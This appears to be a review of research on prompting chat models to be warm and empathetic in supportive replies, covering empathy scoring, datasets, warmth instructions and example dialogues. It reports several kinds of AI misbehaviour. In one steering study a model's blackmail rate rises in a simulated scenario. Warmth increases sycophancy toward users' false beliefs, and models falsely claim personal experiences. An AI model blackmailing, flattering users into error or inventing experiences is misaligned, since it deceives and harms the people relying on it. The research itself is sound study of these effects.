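# Prompting chat models to express emotion in supportive replies: methods, effects on wording, and how readers judge the result

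## What a supportive reply contains and how its emotional content is measured

A supportive reply is a chat model's response to someone who has shared an emotional experience, such as a death, break-up, lost job or promotion, and is meant to comfort, understand or help them. Its emotional content is whatever it says about feelings. It may name the user's emotion, validate it (treat it as reasonable) or express concern. Researchers used to build this behaviour in through training. *Before and After ChatGPT* (Lee, Yoo and colleagues, 2026) reviews 146 studies of dialogue systems for mental health published between 2020 and May 2024, and describes a move from single-task networks with explicit mechanisms for empathy and knowledge to general-purpose language models. Researchers can steer these models largely through the prompt, the text that surrounds the user's message.

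Suppose a user writes, "My dog died on Sunday and I can't face work tomorrow." One reply reads, "Email your manager tonight and ask for a day off." Another reads, "That makes me so sad for you. You must be heartbroken." The first reply may well be more useful, but it has no emotional content. The second expresses an emotion in its first sentence and shows an understanding of the user's emotion in its second. Its writer could have used the same words without feeling any emotion.

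### Affective and cognitive empathy

Psychologists divide empathy along similar lines. Cognitive empathy is understanding another person's feelings, perspective or situation, and affective empathy is resonating with that state or responding to it emotionally. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a textbook by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026), explains that raters should score the two separately because a response can identify a feeling correctly but convey no warmth, or sound warm but misread the situation.

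Researchers define the kinds of empathy differently. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) defines affective empathy as sharing another's feelings, and reports that language models scored significantly below people on standardized tests of it despite their cognitive strengths. In *From Encoding to Generation*, Bollepally, Yamauchi and West (2026) use the same term for generating an appropriate response. A text generator could fully meet this second definition without sharing any feelings. *Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models* (2025) uses a prompt that includes a third kind, compassionate empathy, which adds being moved to help.

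In *The Muddy Waters of Modeling Empathy in Language*, Lahnala, Welch and colleagues (2025) trained models on one task and then adapted them to another, using 18 prediction tasks from nine datasets related to empathy. How finely a task defined empathy, and how directly its labels matched that definition, predicted the effect of the earlier training on the later task better than features such as sample size or vocabulary. It therefore seems safer to say which component of empathy a prompt changes than that it makes a reply "more empathetic".

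Being moved is the hardest of these to study, and researchers look inside the model for it. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts that affect behaviour in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. When they strengthened the representation for "desperate" and suppressed the one for "calm", the rate of blackmail in a simulated corporate scenario rose from 22% to 72%. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) accept that Claude detects emotional significance but doubt that this amounts to emotion. Fear in a person narrows attention, speeds up decisions and changes motivation for as long as it lasts, whereas in their view Claude's representations alter the output as any other feature of the context would. They require evidence of a similarly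 broad, sustained change, but not a body or conscious feeling.

Experiments on prompting cannot settle this dispute, because they measure only wording and readers' reactions to it. However, a model's internal states can contain information about the user's emotion that its reply does not show. Bollepally and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal states of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. The best one picked the right emotion out of ten for 63.6% of held-out descriptions, against 54.6% for a classifier that used only the words and 10% for chance. On an internal measure of similarity to the user's emotion, the model's replies scored about half as high as the user's messages (0.125 against 0.239), with the largest drops for "angry" and "furious". The drop is not necessarily a fault, since someone who is furious may not want a furious answer.

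### Scoring empathy in text: EPITOME

To measure emotional content, raters need features they can identify in the text. *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support* (Sharma, Miner and colleagues, 2020) presents EPITOME, a framework developed with clinical psychologists that adapts scales from face-to-face settings to written peer support. It has three components. An emotional reaction expresses warmth, compassion or concern. An interpretation communicates an understanding of what the person feels or has gone through. An exploration asks about feelings or experiences that the person has not stated. Each component scores 0 if absent, 1 if weak and 2 if strong. The sample phrases below all answer someone who is about to have an anxiety attack.

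| Component | Weak (1) | Strong (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction | "Everything will be fine" | "I feel really sad for you" |
| Interpretation | "I understand how you feel" | "This must be terrifying" |
| Exploration | "What happened?" | "Are you feeling alone right now?" |

A 2 differs from a 1 mostly in specificity, because the stronger reply names an emotion or an experience. Replies that only give advice or facts score 0 on every component. The suggestion to email the manager therefore scores 0 out of 6, while the reply about heartbreak scores 4, losing two points because it asks no questions. The scale does not measure practical help, so a reply that scores 0 may still be useful.

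In the terms used above, emotional reactions correspond to affective empathy and interpretations to cognitive empathy. Sharma and colleagues count explorations as cognitive too. They define an emotional reaction as expressing what the supporter experienced on reading the post, which makes sense for a human volunteer but is awkward to apply to AI. When a model writes "I feel really sad for you", a rater can give the sentence full marks but can't check whether the model feels sad.

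Eight trained crowdworkers applied the scheme to 10,143 pairs of posts and responses from TalkLife, a peer-support network, and from mental health forums on Reddit. Their average agreement was 0.69 on Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Strong emotional reactions appeared in only 6% of the responses, strong interpretations in 26% and strong explorations in 15%. The researchers then trained a classifier to assign the scores with roughly 80% accuracy and ran it on 235,000 TalkLife interactions. The average total was 1.09 out of 6. A chat model can easily exceed this average, since one specific, sympathetic sentence already scores 2, but the average comes from responses by untrained volunteers.

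People seeking help also responded differently to the components. Replies with strong expressions of empathy got 45% more likes than replies without them. Those with strong explorations got 44% fewer likes but 47% more responses, as one might expect of questions. A single total hides this difference. It also doesn't show whether the recipient felt understood, because EPITOME measures the empathy a text expresses, which Sharma and colleagues note may differ from the empathy a seeker perceives. Later work divides replies more finely, into ten tactics such as validation and paraphrasing.

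### The two datasets behind most of the experiments

Rashkin, Smith and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Empathetic Open-domain Conversation Models*, created the EmpatheticDialogues dataset by pairing 810 crowdworkers in the United States. One worker, the speaker, took an emotion label and wrote one to three sentences about a situation in which they had felt that way. The speaker then told the story to another worker, the listener, who responded without seeing the label or the description. The dataset contains 24,850 conversations, which average 4.31 utterances of about 15 words each.

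The 32 labels range from "devastated" and "ashamed" to "proud" and "grateful", and they appear in nearly equal numbers because the researchers steered workers towards the less popular ones. In a conversation labelled "afraid", the speaker reports strange noises around the house at night, and the listener answers "oh no! That's scary!" and asks what they might be. Later experiments can use the label to check a model's guess about the user's emotion, and the listener's line as a reference for judging the model's reply. *Empathetic Conversational Systems* (2022), a review, counted 26 studies that had used the dataset for evaluation, and Bollepally and colleagues still drew on it in October 2026.

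Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) argue in *Towards Emotional Support Dialog Systems* that a supporter has to explore the person's problem and help them cope with it, as well as acknowledge their feelings. Their dataset, ESConv, therefore contains long conversations, of about 30 utterances, between help-seekers and crowdworkers who had passed a training course. Only 425 of 5,449 applicants passed. The course taught three stages of support (exploration, comforting and action) adapted from psychologist Clara Hill's theory of helping skills.

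In ESConv, the supporter chose a support strategy, or type of help, before writing each message. These strategy labels make the dataset useful for studying prompts that instruct a model to plan its reply.

| Support strategy | Share of supporters' messages |
|---|---|
| Question | 20.9% |
| Affirmation and reassurance | 16.1% |
| Providing suggestions | 15.6% |
| Self-disclosure | 9.4% |
| Reflection of feelings | 7.8% |
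| Information | 6.1% |
| Restatement or paraphrasing | 5.9% |
| Others (such as greetings and thanks) | 18.1% |

Reflection of feelings and reassurance together make up less than a quarter of the messages. Other strategies can also carry emotional content, but trained supporters evidently spent much of their time on something other than emotion. Questions were common early in a conversation and suggestions were common later, while the amount of comforting stayed fairly steady. A prompt requiring emotional language in every turn would depart from this pattern.

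Help-seekers rated the intensity of their negative emotion at 4.04 out of 5 before the conversation and 2.14 after it. Selection explains some of this improvement, because a drop of at least one point was one of the usual conditions for keeping a conversation in the dataset. The original release had 1,053 conversations and the current one has 1,300. *Right Destination, Wrong Journey* (Gong, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the dataset as its main example of real human support, but notes that the supporters were trained peers, not professional counsellors.

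### The parts of a prompt

*Harnessing the Power of Large Language Models for Empathetic Response Generation* (Qian, Zhang and Liu, 2023) uses a prompt template with four parts. The first is a task definition, which describes a speaker with an emotional story and a listener who responds. Under the guideline, the second part, the model plays the listener and writes only the next turn. The third part is optional and contains in-context examples, which are complete sample dialogues that the model can imitate without retraining. The last part is the dialogue so far, ending with the user's latest message. Prompting with no examples is called zero-shot, and prompting with a few is called few-shot; Qian and colleagues try zero, one and five examples.

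Each technique for changing the emotional content of a reply acts at a particular point in this template.

| Technique | Where it acts | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | Task definition or guideline | A request for warmth, or for attention to feelings |
| Example dialogues | The optional examples | Conversations whose style the model can copy |
| Two-stage generation | An extra step before the reply | The model's own guess at the user's emotion and situation |
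| Support strategy | The guideline or an extra step | The type of helping move for this turn |
| Outside knowledge | The dialogue so far | Commonsense inferences: short guesses about a person's intent, need, want or reaction |

For the user whose dog died, two-stage generation might first produce "grief, after losing a pet" and then a reply based on that description. A commonsense inference might be that the user wants to stay at home. A strategy prompt might tell the model to reflect the user's feelings now and postpone the email to the manager until a later turn.

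Comparisons with a "plain" prompt need some care because that prompt may already include an instruction to attend to feelings. The task definition used by Qian and colleagues says that the listener should recognize and acknowledge the other person's feelings as much as possible. Their zero-shot condition includes this instruction but no examples, so any gain from a further technique is in addition to the instruction's effect.

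### The measures

Three automatic measures recur in these experiments:

- Distinct-n is the share of word sequences of length n in the output that are different from one another, so a model that keeps reusing the same phrases scores low.
- BLEU measures how many short word sequences a reply shares with a reference reply, such as the human listener's line in EmpatheticDialogues.
- BERTScore also compares a reply with a reference, but matches words by the similarity of their numerical representations in a language model, which gives credit for near-synonyms.

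The others rely on judgement:

- In human ratings, people score each reply on a fixed scale, for example from 1 to 5 for empathy, coherence, informativeness and fluency.
- In a pairwise preference test, or A/B test, people see two replies to the same dialogue and choose the better one, sometimes with the option of a tie.
- With a model as judge, a language model such as GPT-4 does the rating or choosing in place of people.

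Human ratings and BLEU reward different things. A human rater could score "I'm so sorry, you must be heartbroken" highly, but the same reply could do badly on BLEU, which measures overlap with the wording of a reference reply, if the listener in the dataset wrote "oh no, what breed was he?"

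## Plain instructions to be warm or empathetic

The simplest way to change the emotional content of a reply is to ask for it. A developer can write "be warm and empathetic" in the system prompt, the block of instructions that comes before the conversation. Other versions give the model a role, such as friend or therapist, or define empathy for it. None of them adds any information about the user. They are also the baseline that more elaborate techniques have to beat, so it matters how much they achieve alone. (Prompts that list the tactics a reply should use come up later, with templates.)

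### Defining empathy in the prompt

The most direct test of including a definition of empathy in the prompt used GPT-4, which is now an older model. In *Is ChatGPT More Empathetic than Humans?*, Welivita and Pu (2024) had GPT-4 answer the opening messages of 2,000 EmpatheticDialogues conversations, spread across the dataset's 32 emotions, under each of two prompts. The plain prompt contained only a length limit and a statement that the model was talking to a human. The second prompt defined cognitive, affective and compassionate empathy, the last of which includes being moved to help, and instructed the model to respond empathetically within the same length limit.

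Six hundred people from the crowdsourcing site Prolific rated the replies. One group of 200 saw the human listeners' replies, another saw GPT-4's replies to the plain prompt, and a third saw GPT-4's replies to the prompt with the definition. Each person rated ten replies as bad, okay or good compared with how they would have responded. They did not know whether a person or a model had written the replies. Welivita and Pu scored these ratings as 1, 2 and 3.

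| | Human listener | GPT-4, plain prompt | GPT-4, empathy defined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, all emotions | 2.32 | 2.56 | 2.58 |
| Mean, positive emotions | 2.36 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| Mean, negative emotions | 2.29 | 2.47 | 2.51 |
| Share rated good | 49% | 63% | 65% |

GPT-4 clearly beat the human listeners under either prompt, but the difference between the two prompts was not statistically significant (p = 0.27), even though the design favoured the prompt with the definition because raters had just read a tutorial containing the same text. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4's training had already made empathetic replies its default. However, the coarse scale may have hidden some improvement, because nearly two thirds of the replies to the plain prompt already had the top rating and raters could not score a better reply any higher.

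Welivita and Pu see more value in the definition for readers who are more empathetic themselves. Raters who scored higher on a questionnaire about their own empathy tended to rate GPT-4's replies higher, and this trend was steepest with the definition, where it was significantly steeper than for human replies. However, the difference in slope between the two prompts, which is the comparison that isolates the definition's effect, was not significant (p = 0.075).

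The definition also did not stop GPT-4 from giving unrequested advice. Welivita and Pu used a classifier to label the ways each reply tried to help. With the definition in the prompt, advice without permission made up 17% of the labels in replies that raters called bad, compared with 10% in those they called good. The definition sometimes softened the advice. When one speaker complained that a manager was offloading her own work, GPT-4 suggested raising it with a supervisor or HR under the plain prompt (rated okay). With the definition, it asked whether the speaker had considered doing so (rated good).

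A later paper, *Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models*, keeps the wording of these definitions and uses them one at a time. It prompts a model to improve an existing reply's cognitive empathy first, then its affective and compassionate empathy.

Current models still seem to be warm by default. *FIGS* (2026) tested how eight models, including GPT-6-Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, handle users' feelings and mistaken views. It found that under an ordinary prompt the models were often too agreeable but rarely cold. Asking for empathy therefore probably adds even less now than it did with GPT-4.

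### More warmth without more understanding

An instruction to be empathetic can change a reply's tone without improving the understanding it shows of the situation. In one example from Welivita and Pu's materials, a speaker had run a red light at 2 a.m., thinking nobody was around, and a police officer had caught them. The dataset labeled the emotion "embarrassed", but GPT-4 did not see this label.

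**Example: one message, answered under two instructions and by a person**

| Who replied | Response to the event | Advice | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, plain prompt | "That's unfortunate." | "it's important to follow traffic rules at all times for safety" | Bad |
| GPT-4, empathy defined | Sympathy ("I'm really sorry to hear that happened") and a guess that the speaker felt frustrated | "it's important to always follow traffic rules for safety" | Bad |
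| Human listener | "I'm glad you didn't get into an accident though" | "Please be careful next time" | Good |

With the definition, GPT-4 opened sympathetically instead of curtly, but it then gave the same lecture. It also named an emotion, which would probably score for interpretation on the EPITOME scale, but it named frustration instead of embarrassment. The human listener wrote nothing about the speaker's feelings, but thought of what could have happened on that road and asked whether the officer had written a ticket.

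A model can satisfy a request for warmth with phrases that suit almost any bad news, such as "I'm really sorry to hear that". To show understanding, it has to work out what the event meant to that particular person, and the word "empathetic" doesn't help it do that.

Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, measured something similar with role prompts. They had Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from 2024, answer 200 posts from people seeking support, and began each prompt with one line assigning the model a role. A classifier trained on EPITOME's human ratings scored each component of empathy in the replies from 0 to 2. The table shows the change from a neutral prompt that assigned the role "person".

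| Role | Emotional reaction | Interpretation | Exploration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathetic person | +0.175 | −0.25 | −0.11 |
| Psychotherapist | −0.08 | −0.27 | −0.01 |
| Engineer | −0.175 | +0.21 | 0.00 |
| Cynical person | −0.55 | −0.33 | +0.06 |

When the model was given the role of an "empathetic person", its replies expressed more concern but showed less understanding and contained fewer questions. The psychotherapist role did not raise any of the three scores. Ha and colleagues also tried four hand-written instructions on three small models, and none of the instructions changed one component without changing the others.

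These figures need a good deal of caution because they come from single runs, no human readers rated the replies, and the engineer's combination of less concern and more interpretation did not recur on the other two models. The interpretation scores look especially unreliable. When Ha and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score a set of Llama's replies with the same rubric, its average for interpretation was 1.875, while the classifier's was 0.46. Given that gap, a fall of 0.25 in one scorer's ratings is suggestive at best.

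Research on newer models still commonly uses role prompts. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) gives GPT-5.6 Luna the role of a "close friend" or a "licensed therapist", because people who seek support from chat models often treat them as one or the other. The results for "psychotherapist" are a reason not to assume that a professional title gives a model professional skill.

### Tone settings in ChatGPT

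ChatGPT users no longer have to write such instructions themselves. OpenAI added a warmth setting on 19 December 2025, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. OpenAI's help page *Characteristics in ChatGPT* lists three levels: More, Default and Less. More is supposed to make replies sound kinder and more sincere. Less is supposed to make them more neutral but just as long and complete, which may suit people who find soothing phrases irritating. Enthusiasm has a separate setting with the same levels.

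The page shows a warmer and a cooler answer to a request for job interview tips. The warmer one opens with "You've got this" and recommends strong stories, practising aloud and showing curiosity about the team. The cooler one also covers researching the company and confirming the logistics. The warmer answer contains less advice in this case, though one pair of examples proves little.

ChatGPT also offers whole personalities, including Friendly, Candid, Efficient and Cynical. In OpenAI's example, someone read a user's message an hour ago and hasn't replied, and the user asks whether they are overthinking it. The Efficient answer begins, "You are assuming intent from silence." The Friendly answer begins, "Probably. But that's not a moral failing", and goes on to explain how the mind fills in gaps. Both answers make the point that an hour's silence means very little, but only the Friendly one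 has much emotional content.

OpenAI states that a personality changes how ChatGPT communicates but not its capabilities or safety rules. Style and substance may not be fully separable, however.

### The cost in accuracy

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested warmth mainly by fine-tuning models (training them further). They had GPT-4o rewrite the replies in 1,617 real conversations to be warmer, then fine-tuned five models, from the small Llama-8b up to GPT-4o, on the result. The study's 2025 preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, gives the rewriting instructions, which told GPT-4o to write like "someone's closest and most supportive friend" and validate the user's feelings while leaving every fact unchanged.

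The retrained models then answered questions on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Their error rates were on average 7.43 percentage points higher than the original models'. (The abstract cites increases of 10 to 30 points rather than this average.) The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, as in "What is the capital of France? I think the answer is London." Agreeing with users whether or not they are right is known as sycophancy.

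The gap in errors between the warmth-trained and original models widened to 11.9 points when users said they felt sad, but did not change significantly when they expressed anger or happiness. Warmth training therefore reduced accuracy most for the people most likely to want a warm reply.

In a separate test, Ibrahim and colleagues put warmth instructions in the system prompts of Llama-70b, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o without retraining the models. Accuracy could still fall, but the drops were smaller than with retraining and varied more between models and tasks. The largest were 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b, both when users stated false beliefs. These are worst cases, so they are not directly comparable with the averages for retraining.

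Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, dispute that warmth explains the drop in accuracy. They retrained models on the same kind of conversations without any warm rewriting, and accuracy still fell. Llama-3.1-8B lost 14 points on a maths test and 9 on a test of common misconceptions. They attribute the drop mainly to training data that looks unlike the test questions. However, Ibrahim and colleagues had run their own control, rewriting the conversations in a cold style, and the models trained on those did about as well as the original models or better. The two controls are hard to compare, partly because Shi and colleagues used roughly ten times as many conversations.

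For prompting, this dispute matters less. A system prompt involves no retraining, so unsuitable training data can't explain any loss it causes. Shi and colleagues also tested eight system prompts on GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, ranging from a minimal one that discouraged emotional language to an extreme one that put emotional connection first. One of the eight reproduced the general warmth instruction from Ibrahim and colleagues. Warmth reliably raised the scores that GPT-4o, acting as judge, gave to the models' answers to mental health questions. Its effects on other tasks were mixed:

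| Model | Task | Minimal prompt | General warmth prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Trivia | 73.2% | 62.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Maths | 39.0% | 64.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Medical reasoning | 43.4% | 21.7% |

Shi and colleagues suspect that Llama's large gain in maths came from the longer, more detailed prompt, which may have helped it reason step by step. If so, the gain has little to do with warmth, and prompt length could also be distorting the other comparisons.

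Their most practical result came from a prompt telling models to be warm about emotional content and direct about facts. With it, GPT-4o-mini got its highest trivia score of all eight prompts and stayed within about one point of its baseline in maths. But models sometimes over-applied the prompt's warning against unnecessary warmth and gave less empathetic answers to people who needed support. None of the prompts reduced sycophancy much. On questions designed to invite it, GPT-4o-mini gave the sycophantic answer 89% of the time and Llama 77%, even with the best prompt.

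All the models in these warmth experiments date from 2024 or soon after, so the size of the drawback in current models is unknown. *FIGS* tested the opposite instruction, using a system prompt that told eight 2026 models to put accuracy first. All eight became less sycophantic but worse at validating users' feelings appropriately. Changing the wording only partly helped. In a smaller test of four models, a three-sentence accuracy prompt made three worse at validation, and a version that explicitly allowed warmth still made two worse.

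## Example dialogues in the prompt

A developer who can't get the right tone by describing it can put example dialogues in the prompt instead, which is called few-shot prompting. A language model predicts each word (or piece of a word) of its reply from all the text before it, so the examples affect the reply only as part of that text.

The choice of examples may therefore matter a good deal. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *What Makes Good In-Context Examples for GPT-3?*, found that GPT-3's results on general language tasks depended heavily on which examples were used, and that examples similar to the input consistently beat random ones. Their tasks included answering factual questions and turning tables into sentences. The benefit might not carry over to supportive replies, because there is no single right answer to give someone who has just lost a dog.

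### Choosing the examples

The simplest method is to choose examples at random. Qian and colleagues drew their random examples from the training portion of EmpatheticDialogues. The grieving dog owner's prompt might then include a conversation about a lottery win.

The alternatives search for a close match. A sentence encoder, which is a separate and much smaller model, turns each text into a list of numbers, or vector. The one that Qian and colleagues used produces 768 numbers per text. Texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions, and cosine similarity measures how closely two directions agree:

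similarity(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths. A result of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, and 0 means they have no relation.

In an invented example with two numbers per text instead of 768, the encoder turns "My dog died on Sunday" into (4, 3), and the stored dialogues include "We had to put our cat down" at (3, 4) and "I won a raffle" at (−3, 4). All three vectors have length 5. The similarity to the cat dialogue is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, and the similarity to the raffle dialogue is (−12 + 12) / 25 = 0, so the system puts the cat dialogue in the prompt.

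Methods differ in which texts they compare. Qian and colleagues join all the turns of the conversation so far into one long string and look for training dialogues with a similar string. Lee, Lim and Choi (2022), in *Does GPT-3 Generate Empathetic Dialogues?*, compare the speakers' written descriptions of their situations instead. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Encode the situation of every training conversation.
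2. Encode the situation of the test conversation.
3. Calculate the similarity between the test situation and each training situation, and sort the results.
4. Put the dialogues with the highest scores in the prompt, with the closest match last, next to the user's own conversation.

For the situation "I'm starting a new job next week, and I am super nervous", this search found two dialogues whose speakers were also nervous about new jobs, with similarities of 0.994 and 0.974. In both, the listener asks what the job is and then reassures the speaker. One says "You will do great!" and the other says there is "Nothing to be nervous about". The second is a poor example of validation because the listener tells the speaker that the feeling has no basis. The search compares only situations, so it cannot screen out poor replies.

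Retrieval also returns an example even when nothing fits. For a speaker with a nest of yellow jackets in the front yard, the best match (similarity 0.45) was a dialogue about a huge stuffed bear in the speaker's front yard, in which the listener suggested ignoring the bear.

Two people can also describe similar events but feel differently about them. *Improving Empathetic Dialogue through Prompt Augmentation and Vector Modulation* (Zhu, 2025) names this as a weakness of searching by meaning alone. Lee and colleagues' other method addresses it by sorting the training conversations by the dataset's 32 emotion labels and searching only those with the same label as the test conversation. For a "hopeful" speaker who had just come from a job interview, it retrieved two examples about interviews, both of which had gone well.

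The drawback is a much smaller pool of roughly 600 conversations per emotion. For example, one "surprised" speaker got a bowling ball stuck on their hand and went down the lane with it. The closest match among the other surprised speakers had won a little money on the lottery (0.43), and that dialogue ends with the listener congratulating them.

| Method | What the search compares | What it needs when the user writes |
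|---|---|---|
| Random | Nothing | Nothing |
| Similar dialogue | The conversation so far | The conversation |
| Similar situation | Descriptions of the situation | A description of the user's situation |
| Similar situation, same emotion | Descriptions within one emotion group | The description and the user's emotion |

### GPT-3 with and without examples

Lee and colleagues compared random selection of example dialogues with their own two selection methods, using an early version of GPT-3 not trained as a chat assistant. They used the EmpatheticDialogues test set and gave the model zero, one or two examples. Every prompt introduced the conversation as one with "an empathetic AI assistant", so even the prompts without examples contained a plain instruction. Classifiers scored the replies on the three EPITOME components.

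The researchers doubted that a higher score always meant a better reply. In one of their examples, a speaker says that deepening their connection to God is the most important thing in their life. Blender, a small chatbot trained on EmpatheticDialogues, replies, "I'm sorry to hear that. What is your connection to god?" The classifiers gave this reply the top score for emotional reaction and exploration. The human listener had written "I think that is a lovely thing", which scored 0 on all three components.

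Lee and colleagues therefore proposed a second measure, DIFF-EPITOME, which compares each generated reply with the human listener's reply at the same point. For each component separately, it is the average squared difference between the two scores:

D = (1/N) × Σ (hᵢ − gᵢ)²

Here N is the number of test dialogues, hᵢ is the score of the human reply to dialogue i, and gᵢ is the score of the generated reply. A lower value means the model's expression of empathy is closer to the listeners'. Because scores run from 0 to 2, each dialogue adds 0, 1 or 4 to the sum. Blender's condolences add 4 for emotional reaction and 4 for exploration.

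| | No examples | Two random | Two with similar situation | Two with similar situation, same emotion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional reaction | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Interpretation | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Exploration | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
| Distance from human, emotional reaction | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Distance from human, interpretation | 0.79 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
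| Distance from human, exploration | 1.26 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

These figures come from the paper's appendix. The main text gives slightly different ones for prompts with two examples (0.622 instead of 0.628 for emotional reaction with emotion-matched examples), but the pattern is the same.

Adding example dialogues to the prompt lowered GPT-3's exploration score but did not make it express more warmth or concern. Most of the drop came with the first example, when a single emotion-matched dialogue lowered the score from 0.50 to 0.33. The scores for emotional reactions and explorations both moved closer to the human listeners' scores, while the score for interpretations moved further away.

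Random examples produced almost all of this effect. On emotional reactions, the distance from the human replies was 0.67 with random examples and 0.66 with the most carefully chosen ones. GPT-3's output was partly random and the results come without margins of error, so I wouldn't treat a gap that small as meaningful.

Careful selection had a clearer advantage on one other measure. A separate classifier checked whether each reply fitted the speaker's emotion label, and 18% did with emotion-matched examples, 15% with random ones and 16% with none. But that classifier picks the right label only 40% of the time, so this is weak evidence.

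The distance can fall while the average score stays the same, because the distance depends on where the model expresses emotion as well as how much. Suppose the human listener scores 2 on one dialogue and 0 on another. A model that scores 0 and 2 has the same average, but a distance of 4. Scores of 2 and 0 would give a distance of 0, and scores of 1 and 1 a distance of 1. So the improvement in GPT-3's emotional reactions could mean that it expressed emotion at more appropriate points, or just that it had fewer extreme scores.

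Lee and colleagues also had people rate replies, and DIFF-EPITOME tracked those ratings more closely than the raw EPITOME scores did. A high score for emotional reaction did not mean that raters found a reply more empathetic. Their explanation, that emotional reactions have to come at the right moment, fits the Blender example.

However, resembling a human listener only helps if the listener replied well. *Distilling Empathy from Large Language Models* gives an example in which a speaker leaves a Taco Bell angry and the human replies, "NOT THE TACOS!!!!" Human raters gave that reply a lower empathy score than any of the four models' replies they saw, which were more conventionally sympathetic. A model would score worse on DIFF-EPITOME for being more sympathetic than the joke. The joke may still have cheered the speaker up. Annotators for *RedditESS* (2025), a dataset of support on Reddit,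 noted that brief or offbeat replies can resonate if they suit the person's needs.

### Two limits of the experiment

Both of Lee and colleagues' search methods used information that a deployed system doesn't have. The dataset provided the situation description and the emotion label, but a real user supplies only messages. Qian and colleagues avoid this problem by searching by the conversation so far.

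Another workaround is to have the model predict the emotion first. *Following the TRACE* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4o to assign the conversation one of six broad emotions, then searches for training dialogues with that emotion and a similar enough situation. If there are none, the system drops the emotion requirement, but it still relies on the dataset's situation text. Removing the retrieved examples cut the share of distinct word pairs in the replies from 48% to 39%, but the comparison measured only variety of wording, not whether the examples made replies more empathetic.

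The other limit is that the human test compared GPT-3 with Blender, not few-shot with zero-shot prompting. Three annotators judged 100 test dialogues. In half of them, GPT-3 received only the user's last message, and the annotators preferred its reply 47% of the time and Blender's 32%. In the other half, it received the whole conversation, and the two models tied at 37% each. Agreement between annotators was low (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.26, where 1 is perfect).

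That tie raises some doubt about DIFF-EPITOME as a measure. Giving GPT-3 the whole conversation had brought it closer to the human listeners on all three components, but it did no better against Blender. This is not strong evidence against the measure, because the two halves used different dialogues. The test also doesn't show that people prefer replies written with examples.

### What the examples pass on

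If random dialogues work nearly as well as matched ones, the model probably learns how to reply from them more than anything about the user's situation. The fall in exploration is consistent with this, since human listeners in EmpatheticDialogues ask fewer questions as a conversation goes on, and GPT-3 also asked fewer when its prompt included their dialogues.

Example dialogues also change word choice. Qian and colleagues report that with five random examples, the replies of ChatGPT (the 2023 model GPT-3.5-turbo) overlapped more with the human listeners' wording, and BLEU for one- and two-word sequences rose from 6.19 to 7.85. Similar examples raised it less, to 7.07, but produced the most varied wording. Human readers were almost evenly split between the replies prompted with similar examples and replies written without examples. The examples and the reference replies come from the same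 pool of crowdworkers, so a rise in BLEU mostly shows that the model has started to write like them.

Adding examples to the prompt can change an individual reply only slightly. One speaker had found an old photo album and missed the simplicity of the 1990s. Without examples, ChatGPT said it was nice to look back on "old memories" and remember "the good times". With similar examples, it changed these phrases to "those simpler times" and "the good moments". In another conversation, about a man whose dream girl seemed to like someone else, the examples led it to add advice to focus on things that made him happy, which offered extra help but no extra emotional content.

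The effect of examples on reply length is harder to judge from these experiments. GPT-3's replies averaged about 15 words with or without examples, which is also the average in EmpatheticDialogues. A few one-line replies in the prompt would presumably have more effect on a current chat model that writes several paragraphs by default, because its answers have more room to get shorter.

Human turns within the conversation itself also affect what models write. In *Move by Move*, Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT 5.6 Terra write the therapist's next turn in transcripts of real therapy sessions, then run whole sessions with a simulated patient. The mix of questions, reflections, interpretations and other moves differed markedly between the two settings. They attribute this to the influence of the human therapist's earlier turns on both the style and the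 function of the model's next turn. The patients also differed, so those turns may not explain the whole difference, but the result suggests that 2026 models still follow human examples closely.

Some of what models copy from the examples is unsuitable for a machine. Lee and colleagues print one prompt in full, with two emotion-matched examples about Christmas. Their template relabels the human listener as "Empathy AI", so the prompt contains an AI that loves Christmas, has children and enjoys "Seeing my kids open their gifts". In the conversation that follows, the user has been to a U2 concert they never thought they could afford, and GPT-3 replies, "It was awesome! I love U2."

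GPT-3 had not been to the concert, and a model that mentions a shared taste or experience makes a false claim about itself. Human listeners commonly do this to show interest, and self-disclosure is one of the support strategies in ESConv. "I love U2" is very close to the example's "I love Christmas!", but the Christmas dialogues may not be the cause, because the paper doesn't show what GPT-3 would have written to this user without examples.

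A prompt can lead a model to claim personal experience even without sample dialogues. In *When AI Says "I have been in similar situations"*, Goel, Goyal and colleagues (2026) prompted three models to reply like a peer in online communities for people caring for a relative with dementia. Llama-3.1-8B sometimes wrote "I've been in similar situations" or "I've been there too". GPT-4o-mini mostly avoided this and wrote that "many caregivers share these feelings". Words such as "I" and "my" made up 4.2% of the human replies, 1.7% of Llama's and 0.2% of GPT-4o-mini's.

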